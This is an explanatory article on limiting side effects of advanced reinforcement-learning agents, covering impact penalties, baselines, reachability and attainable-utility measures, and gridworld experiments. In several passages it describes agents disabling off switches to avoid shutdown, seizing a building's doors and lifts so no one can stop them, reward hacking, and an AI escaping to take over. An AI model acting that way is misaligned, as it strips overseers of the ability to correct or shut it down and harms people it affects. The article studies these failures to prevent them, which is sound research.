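# Limiting an advanced agent's side effects: impact penalties and imitation of humans

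## Side effects, and why a capable agent would cause them

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. An agent is any system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal; it may be a robot, a program that runs errands on a computer, or a controller in a power station. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, gave the standard example of a robot that breaks a vase in its path while crossing a room. The breakage is a side effect because the robot could have gone around the vase.

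Some side effects are welcome, and most are too small to matter. The concern here is the harmful ones and how they change as agents get better at finding ways to reach their goals. One family of designs penalises the agent for the changes it makes. Two others base its behaviour, wholly or partly, on what people would do.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses

Most work on side effects uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making a series of decisions guided by a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, describes the process as a loop. At each step the world is in some *state*, a complete description that includes where the robot is, which doors are open and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is the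 rule that picks an action in each state, either directly or by giving each action a probability. In simple models the agent sees the whole state, but real agents usually see only part of it, as a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead.

The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by the number of steps it takes to arrive:

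return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent collects it after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action, or *Q-value*, is the return it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only need to take the action with the highest Q-value. This can cause side effects because a vase can influence the choice only through the reward. If the reward does not depend on the vase and going around it takes two extra steps, the detour lowers the return by about 0.02, which is enough to make the agent break the vase.

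An *advanced* agent here means one that plans well over many possible actions, predicts their consequences accurately, and finds ways to get reward that its designers did not think of. An agent can be advanced in this sense without being conscious or malicious.

### Why the things a reward omits come to harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem much of its present form. In its example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption beforehand. The reward function gives zero weight to anything left off the list, so the agent may cause major damage to it for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

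An agent's effects on things its objective doesn't mention could in principle be good as often as bad. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves and a disturbance tends to undo that arrangement. This is plausible for offices and kitchens, but less so where the current state is itself the problem, as in a hospital ward.

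*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers get it roughly right because they were thinking about the task. The second covers how the agent should treat everything else, and it is difficult to specify because it would have to describe whatever might happen beyond the task. The paper also limits its definition of side effects to those that would remain even if the agent found the best possible policy for its reward, so more training does not remove them.

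That narrower definition distinguishes side effects from two related faults, both of which Amodei and colleagues illustrate with a cleaning robot. A robot that pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop has an exploration problem, which better knowledge would fix. A robot that switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess is *reward hacking*, which means collecting the reward without doing the job. The robot that breaks the vase has neither fault, because it has learned its task perfectly and does the job.

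So far the argument shows only that the agent has no reason to protect what its reward omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a reason to expect that the agent will also use those things up. They describe the world by L attributes that people want more of, and add a constraint that prevents all of them from increasing together. The designer writes a reward that covers only J of the attributes, where J < L. The agent then increases this reward for as long as it can.

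Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the shared resource this frees on an attribute the reward does cover. This would raise the reward, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community all matter equally, and the squares of the four amounts may add up to no more than 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5, and anyone who checked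 the system at that point would call it a success. But the reward keeps rising until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. By then the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum does not necessarily reduce total utility. Their second theorem shows that the agent will eventually bring total utility below any given level, whatever algorithm it uses, if two conditions hold. Moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

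The theorem applies to real agents only as far as its assumptions hold. It assumes that the agent optimises a fixed reward to the end, and the recommender did good for half its run. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones, which is not always true, since a parcel robot gains nothing by melting polar ice. The result is best read as a warning that the further an agent optimises its reward, the more likely it is to make trade-offs that people would refuse.

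The same model also supports limiting side effects directly. If the agent keeps every attribute the reward omits at its starting value, and the reward correctly values the rest, then each gain in reward is an equal gain for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it is hard to keep an agent from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has written down. They also examine having a person revise the reward at regular intervals. This depends on the agent changing the world slowly enough for people to react, and not obstructing the revisions.

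Two later results give reason to doubt that a nearly correct reward will be nearly harmless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment in which an agent passes through an intermediate goal on the way to a final one. The final goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state, so the average reward is low. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate goal even a small reward, the best policy is to stay there forever, which earns an average of M/20 in the paper's example. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of error in a reward, however small, there is some reward function within that error that is catastrophic to optimise. The proof doesn't estimate how often designers would choose such a function, and the paper describes the one it uses as unnatural.

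These gaps become more dangerous as agents become more capable. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) says that more capable models can exploit subtler flaws in a reward, and stresses that they can do so without deliberate deception. Arbital's *Low impact*, an essay on hypothetical agents that avoid large side effects of every kind, says that as an agent's abilities grow, more plans become available to it, including some its designers could neither imagine nor check. The essay recalls the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. A weak agent would stop once the cauldron was full because it could think of nothing more to do.

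### Ordinary harm, irreversible harm and catastrophe

Harmful side effects differ in how bad they are and in whether anyone can undo them. Ordinary harm, such as a scuffed wall or a corridor blocked for ten minutes, is limited, and someone can put it right with reasonable effort. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) raises the possibility that a second agent could reverse what the first has done.

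Irreversible harm permanently rules out some possibility, and it comes in degrees. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna describes a game in which a robot can push boxes but not pull them. If the robot pushes a box against a wall, it can still slide the box along the wall, but a box pushed into a corner can never move again. Both pushes are irreversible, but the second eliminates far more options.

Whether an effect can be reversed doesn't determine how severe it is. A broken cup stays broken, but it hardly matters. Amodei and colleagues mention a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Pressing it is a grave act even though the power can be restored.

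A catastrophe is harm so widespread that a society cannot recover from it, or harm that leaves people unable to stop the agent. Krakovna holds that many of the disasters people fear from advanced AI are side effects. In the best-known thought experiment, a machine built to make paperclips converts the Earth into them, and the loss of everything else is incidental to its goal. Krakovna describes work on side effects as a minimal form of alignment, in which the agent may fail to do what people want but at least does not ruin them. Amodei and colleagues preferred to leave such scenarios aside and argue from practical problems with existing methods. This difference in emphasis matters when judging a design, because a method that prevents most small accidents, such as broken vases, may do little against the rare plan that ends in disaster.

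### A delivery robot with four plans

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to compare the designs. A robot delivers parcels in an office building, and its reward counts deliveries, with a small deduction for delay. It has four possible plans.

| Plan | Reward | Measured impact | How often people choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Walk round the vase | 0.8 | 0.3 | 95% |
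| Go straight through the vase | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Seize the building's doors and lifts so that deliveries never stop | 10 | 4 | 0% |

The reward column gives the return on the whole plan, so it serves as a Q-value. The last plan earns 10 because locked doors and busy lifts will never delay a parcel again. Measured impact is the number a designer's formula assigns to the difference between the world after the plan and the world if the robot had done nothing, so doing nothing scores zero.

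A robot that maximises reward takes control of the doors and lifts. Its reward does not account for the people who need them, and those people may no longer be able to reach the robot to switch it off. A less able robot that does not find this plan breaks the vase for an extra 0.2. Both robots have the same reward function, but the more able one causes a small catastrophe instead of a breakage. People choosing at the rates in the table would earn 0.8 on average and break the vase one time in twenty-five.

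With an **impact penalty**, the robot considers all four plans but subtracts from each plan's reward an amount that grows with the plan's measured impact. An **imitator** picks each plan as often as its *demonstrator*, the person it learned from, would. The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to records of what people did. The **middle position** between these two lets the robot seek reward but keeps it near a human-like *base policy*, either by penalizing departures or by having it sample from the higher-scoring part of what that policy would do.

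The last two designs respond to the same difficulty as the first. *Alignment via Generalization* observes that nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula. Copying human drivers looks like a natural substitute, but the paper counts the copy as another imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues came close to the middle position when they suggested starting from a policy known to be safe but mediocre and improving on it.

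The designs differ in which actions the agent considers. A robot with an impact penalty considers seizing the lifts and has to calculate a penalty large enough to reject the plan, whereas a perfect imitator gives that plan zero probability. They also differ in what the robot must know. To measure impact, it needs to predict how the building would have fared without it. To imitate, it needs to know what a person would do in the same situation, including a person who has noticed something the robot's sensors missed. Whether either design prevents a catastrophe or only makes one less likely depends on the accuracy of numbers like the 4 and the 0% in the last row. A faulty formula might have returned 0.4 instead of 4, and a person might make a choice that no one on record has made. The remaining risks differ too. An agent under a penalty may find a change that its formula fails to count. An imitator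 will break the vase as often as people do and, if it copies them well enough, may acquire their capacity for scheming as well as their caution.

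## The case for penalising distance from a baseline

The case for an impact penalty starts from how hard it is to write down everything people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI whose goal is to filter the spam from an email account. A weak system would sort messages, but a very powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein would require such a system to change the world very little, whatever its goal, instead of listing everything it must not do. A spam filter built this way would catch a few more messages and change little else.

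*Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of these proposals, gives several reasons why impact may be easier to specify than human values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change, and if they disagree about its size, a cautious designer can use the highest estimate. Errors also matter less, because a formula that exaggerates impact makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous. Rough indicators are enough. Losing the moon, for example, would have so many knock-on effects that a formula could count it as an impact even if nobody cared about the moon itself.

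None of these reasons comes from an experiment, and none removes the need to consider human values. On AXRP, Krakovna doubted that any measure could be both useful and neutral about values. She gave the example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people might mind only if the water was special. She still saw an advantage in stating the low-impact part of a reward separately, since people might find it easier to inspect.

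### Reward minus a penalty

The design subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = r(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ; bₜ)

Here r(sₜ) is the task reward in the current state sₜ, and bₜ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of impact reduces the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the baseline from the deviation measure to trace each kind of bad behaviour to one or the other.

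Impact-penalty methods subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead of imposing a fixed rule, as earlier methods often did, because some tasks require irreversible changes. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid an agent from making an omelette, since it can't unbreak the eggs. A penalty lets the agent break eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still deters it from breaking a vase to save a couple of steps.

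The same flexibility means that a big enough reward could outweigh the penalty for a disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore cap the task reward, but not the penalty, at a level the agent can nearly reach by modest means. For the delivery robot from the previous section, with λ = 2, walking round the vase scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, going through it scores 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and seizing the doors and lifts scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, so the robot seizes them. If the task reward can't exceed 1, seizing them scores 1 − 8 = −7, and the robot walks round the vase. The weight λ still matters, because at λ = 3 even the walk scores below zero and the robot does nothing.

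Designers also add terms to a reward for a different purpose, to help an agent learn faster. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a paper of the same name, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so the bicycle does best by circling forever. In 1998, two researchers found that their simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

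Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the added reward. In the form they recommend, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for each move from s to s′ according to the change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If potential rises towards the goal, the bicycle loses by riding back the reward it gained by riding forward, so it gains nothing by circling. In general, adding F lowers the Q-value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the best policy stay the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

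An impact penalty has to give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The robot that smashes the vase is already following the best policy for its reward, so an added term that preserved that policy would not stop it. Some penalties still use part of the idea behind the guarantee. *All’s Well That Ends Well* proposes a penalty based on the distance between states and proves that its total depends only on the agent's final impact. A robot that moves a chair and puts it back incurs no total penalty. It is penalised if it leaves the chair out of place, so the penalty can change which policy is best.

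### What the world is compared with

The simplest baseline is the **starting state**, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate what happens otherwise with an agent whose only task is to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The sushi is uneaten at the start, so once the customer eats it, the world differs from the baseline and the agent incurs a penalty. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is an example of interference.

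A second baseline is **inaction from the start**, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalised for the empty dish but would be penalised for taking the sushi away. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna and others, explains that such a baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, and need not be a good outcome.

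Armstrong and Levinstein used a closely related baseline, a world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. The AI then compares the likely future if the signal gets through with the likely future if the gas blocks it.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities because otherwise almost any act would have an enormous impact. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks a different candidate partly because the breakfast had apricots in it. The breakfast changes the election's outcome, but nobody could have predicted this, so they argue that the AI's impact was low.

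The world in which the AI does nothing is a clearer target for comparison than a better world, say one without cancer and without terrible side effects. The essay *low impact versus low side effects* warns that the AI may be unable to get close to such a better world. It would then trade off different ways of falling short, and might take control of everyone's brains because that brought the actual world closer to the target on most counts.

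But using inaction from the start as the baseline leads to offsetting, where the agent completes its task and then undoes the effects. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for lifting a vase off a belt, which it does at step 2 of 20. Had it done nothing, the vase would have fallen and broken at step 5. The deviation is 1 at every step where the vase is whole but would be broken under the baseline, or the reverse, and λ is 0.05. If the robot leaves the vase safe, the penalty applies for 16 steps and totals 0.80, leaving 0.20 of the reward. If it puts the vase straight back and the vase breaks at step 6, the penalty applies for one step, leaving 0.95. The robot therefore puts the vase back and lets it break.

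The same robot would leave the vase alone if its baseline were the starting state, since the vase was whole at the start. So each of these two baselines avoids the other's fault.

The third option, **stepwise inaction**, compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step alone. The customer still gets the sushi, since doing nothing never prevents that. Once the robot has lifted the vase to safety, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the safe vase becomes the new default and adds no further penalty.

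Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed harm. A vase the robot has just put on a belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the vase in the baseline is broken too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*. They run the world forward from the agent's action and from the no-op, with the agent doing nothing more in either case. They compare the two futures at every later step, giving less weight to steps further ahead. Suppose that, in the example, the difference between rollouts is 1 when the vase breaks in one future but not the other. Lifting the vase then brings a penalty of 0.05, and putting it back brings another 0.05. The robot keeps 0.95 if it leaves the vase safe and 0.90 if it puts it back.

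### How to measure the difference

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal measures **distance over chosen features**. The designer picks millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each possible combination of values, v, has one probability if the AI is on and another if it is off. The penalty depends on the largest gap:

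impact = maxᵥ | P(v | on) − P(v | off) |

The designer hopes that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. The facts need no deep meaning, and the AI only has to estimate them. But the designer must leave out any fact tied directly to the AI's operation, such as its electricity use. The penalty must also stop the AI before it takes control of the world, because an AI that already had control could set every one of these facts to its expected value.

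However, distance is a poor guide to what matters. *Low-impact agency* describes an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if distance is measured by the mass displaced. Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a chemical plant that is penalised for each kilogram of waste. Its controller would choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases more oxygen. Distance also doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad, so breaking a vase and saving one from breaking can receive the same penalty, as *Worrying about the Vase*, an essay on impact measures, points out.

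Reachability gives the measure a direction by asking what the agent can no longer bring about. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. The discount γᵣ is at most 1. If it equals 1, only the chance of ever getting there counts, and if it is smaller, slow routes count for less. The **unreachability** measure is then simply

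d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

which is zero if the agent is already in the baseline state and 1 if it can never return. It can't rise above 1, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, and a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

**Relative reachability** looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline, and averages the losses:

d(s; b) = (1/n) × Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

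The sum is over all n states x of the world. Because of the max, the agent is penalised for options it has lost but gets no credit for new ones.

Krakovna and colleagues work this out for a room with two vases that nobody can mend. The room has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the undamaged room the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can still reach the present state and the one with both broken, but it has lost the other two. With γᵣ = 1,

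d = ¼ × (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = ½

If it breaks both vases, it loses three states and d rises to ¾, whereas unreachability would be 1 in both cases. The value of d also depends on the baseline. Suppose the second vase would have broken anyway, but the agent breaks the first and saves the second. It could have reached two states from the baseline and can no longer reach one of them, so d is ¼.

The measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, but each further vase adds less to the penalty. Every vase the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so k broken vases give d = 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty for a hundred broken vases is almost exactly 1, only twice the 0.5 for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This could help, but it would again require knowledge of what people value. A post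 from the Future of Life Institute (2018) also acknowledges that people may care about changes that remove no options. With γᵣ = 1, a robot that rearranged every desk in an office overnight would receive no penalty if it could put them all back.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. They combined each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and *attainable utility*, which measures how well the agent could still pursue a set of auxiliary goals. For unreachability and relative reachability, they tried γᵣ at both 0.99 and 1. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they compared counting only losses with counting gains as well. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent behaved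 as desired, and 0 means it showed the fault that the world is meant to expose.

The **Box** world is the box-pushing game from the previous section. The shortest route to the goal leaves the box stuck in a corner, but a slightly longer one avoids this. An agent with no penalty scored 0. Agents penalised for unreachability also scored 0 with every baseline. Either push leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box and unable to restore the starting state, so both routes receive the maximum penalty. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1.

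The **Sushi** world is the restaurant with the conveyor belt. An agent with no penalty mostly ignored the dish and scored 0.8. With the starting state as baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties made the agent take the dish away and score 0. The unreachability penalty passed only because the exact starting arrangement is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty was constant and could not affect the agent's choice.

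In the Vase world, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt. With no penalty, it scored 0.98. With inaction from the start as the baseline, relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.99 scored 0, because the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. With γᵣ = 1 and only losses of reachability counted, it left the vase safe. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so that formula doesn't penalise it and the agent has no penalty to offset by putting the vase back.

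The table lists the worlds in which each combination failed.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also Vase if γᵣ = 0.99 | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, unless γᵣ = 1 and only losses count | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase if gains count; mixed results if only losses do | None |

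Inaction from the start, which had done well until then, gave mixed results in a fourth world, where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With this baseline, agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone if the penalty counted gains too. The agent using the one version of relative reachability that had passed all three earlier tests with this baseline disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for stepwise inaction in this world.

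These experiments are good evidence about which behaviour each formula rewards, but much weaker evidence that a penalty would work in a real building. Only the Box world tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect that an ordinary agent causes, while Sushi and Vase test whether the penalty introduces faults of its own. For every penalty in every world, the researchers tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer wanted, including safety. A designer who had such a score for an office would have little need for an impact penalty. The agents also had a perfect model of what would follow from a no-op, and relative reachability required comparisons between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible in larger worlds.

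### Second thoughts about the stepwise baseline

Stepwise inaction did best in these tests, but Krakovna later turned against it. On AXRP she described a robot that must open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline is a house with an open door, where the wind may knock things over or burglars may get in. Closing the door departs from that baseline, so the robot is penalised for it. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the door would have stayed shut, so the robot has a reason to shut it on the way out. That is also offsetting, but of a kind people want.

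She now leans towards using inaction from the start as the baseline, with a better task reward to protect the vase. If the robot received reward on every step that the vase was whole, it would have no reason to put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a robot that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear moment of completion. They suggest drawing a causal graph, which maps what causes what. The agent would leave alone everything that follows from completing the task, such as the vase staying whole, and could undo its other effects, such as the open door. They offer this as a direction for research, and so far it covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

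Doing nothing can also be a disastrous default. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but the designer would have to work out a suitable default for each kind of task. A comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, an essay about interference, raises another worry, that if the penalty leaves out how people react to the agent's actions, the agent benefits from causing its effects through them.

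Inaction from the start has firmer theoretical support as a baseline for avoiding interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* defines this as the condition that an agent with no task reward should gain nothing by departing from the baseline. The paper proves that its method meets this condition in deterministic environments. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had no satisfactory answer for environments that involve chance. If there is a 10% probability that a customer will come in and eat the sushi, the agent should leave the dish alone whether or not the customer comes. Comparing against the average of the two cases does not ensure this.

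### Useful work from systems that change little

A penalty strong enough to prevent disasters might also prevent anything worth doing. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people may report and discuss the mere fact that an AI acted, which could alter economic policy or the future of AI. They suggest several ways to allow one chosen effect. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message to its users from the penalty. This closes off other routes of influence, but the message can still be dangerous.

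A more careful version exempts a result that could have happened by luck. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make that announcement. The AI can raise the chance of success far above one in a thousand, but the world afterwards must look like one in which somebody made a lucky pick.

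In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given the right x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous change. The designers therefore use two AIs, Alice to supply x and Bob to supply y, and write Alice's objective to cover only futures in which Bob is off. In those futures the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses, so supplying the right x changes very little and Alice is penalised very little for it. Bob's objective mirrors hers. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid. But if Alice tried to escape and take over the world, that would also change the futures in which Bob is off, and she would be penalised for it.

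In the same way, a series of low-impact systems may together cause a large change that the designers don't want, even if each system changes little by itself. The arrangement also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were off while observing that it was on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

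Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each robot derive general rules, such as not taking over the world, from the futures in which its partner is off, and then follow those rules when its partner is on. But they found no easy way to exclude rules that are harmless only while the partner is off, such as one under which a nuclear war starts if the partner is on.

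## The case for penalising changes in what can still be achieved

Relative reachability measures a change by the states it puts out of the agent's reach. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures a change by how much it improves or worsens the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers rarely get a reward right the first time. They describe a factory robot whose designers watch it work, notice what the reward left out and correct the reward. This works if the robot goes to the wrong place, but correcting the reward won't restore an expensive machine that the robot has already broken.

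The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward, although nobody has written it down yet. Turner and colleagues propose to protect this ability indirectly, by preserving the robot's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs the parts it makes, so a robot that can still pursue many goals can probably pursue the right one too.

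### The penalty, with two auxiliary goals

The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, each of them a reward function that serves only for measurement. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the Q-value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far each action moves these values from where the no-op would leave them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

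scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

total reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. Without this step, doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping flowers in the vase and carrying chairs to the top floor. The figures below are invented, and each plan counts as a single action. If the robot does nothing, it could still earn 6 on the flowers and 4 on the chairs, so the scale is their sum, 10.

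| Plan | Q-value, flowers | Q-value, chairs | Penalty ÷ scale | Task reward | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the vase | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Go straight through the vase | 0 | 4.2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | −0.24 |
| Seize the doors and lifts | 30 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The robot walks round the vase. Breaking it would end any prospect of flowers, which accounts for nearly all of that plan's penalty. Seizing the doors and lifts would make both auxiliary goals far easier, because nobody could then delay the robot or switch it off, so this plan gets a large penalty. A formula that counted only losses would give it no penalty and a total of 10. As with a distance penalty, a bigger task reward could still outweigh the penalty, and the robot would seize the doors and lifts if the reward were 11 instead of 10.

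### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues argue for penalising an agent that becomes more capable, because a correction is useful only if the designers can still make it. Suppose an agent predicts that people will switch it off unless it acts. If it does nothing, it will be switched off and unable to achieve anything, so every auxiliary Q-value is close to zero. Hiding in the factory would raise all of them. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding, whereas a penalty on any change would be large. An agent that expects to stay on also incurs a penalty if it switches itself off.

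The agent has to compare the effects of acting and doing nothing far enough into the future. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on, the discount factor is 0.996, and the agent will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, the auxiliary goal is worth 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, even though this act decides whether anyone can stop the agent. With the inaction rollouts described in the previous section, the agent compares the two futures after several further steps of doing nothing. By then it is off in the future where it left the switch alone, so the difference is about 250.

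### Why random goals may be enough

The designer can choose auxiliary goals at random instead of guessing which ones resemble the correct goal. Turner and colleagues did this by giving each state of a small world a random reward between 0 and 1. They expected this to work because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to change together. For example, someone who goes hiking will take longer to reach both the airport and the library. If the same holds for most goals, an agent's ability to achieve a few random ones gives information about its ability to achieve the rest.

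The researchers tested this in the Box world from the previous section. Five random draws were enough to produce a goal that discouraged pushing the box into the corner. If the goals had been unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of draws.

Some mathematics supports the other half of the idea, that harmless changes should cost little. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states that the agent can move between, in either direction, within k steps. For any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the best achievable returns from the two states differ by at most

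(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97 and k = 2, the bound is about 2, while the return can be as high as 33. So moving a box that the agent can quickly put back adds little penalty under any goal, random or not. However, an irreversible change might also receive a small penalty if none of the chosen goals depends on what was lost.

### Five small worlds

*Conservative Agency* tested agents in five gridworlds. Options, Offset and Correction correspond to the Box, Vase and off-switch worlds of the previous section. In Correction, the best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task. In Damage, a person paces up and down in the agent's path. In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should let it pass.

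Each agent had at most 20 steps per episode and usually earned 1 for reaching its goal. The researchers recorded a hidden score of −2 if the agent caused the side effect. They used 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Several variants each changed one part of the design.

| Agent | Worlds in which it failed |
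|---|---|
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| AUP, full version | None |
| AUP without a model, so without rollouts | Correction |
| AUP, losses only | Correction |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP, inaction from the start as baseline | Offset |
| Relative reachability, losses only, inaction from the start | Correction, Offset |

Relative reachability compares better with AUP than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues expected that it would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. AUP's success is therefore mostly due to those two choices, and is little evidence about whether it is better to measure goals than states. AUP's clearer advantage is that it takes less computation, because it needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal.

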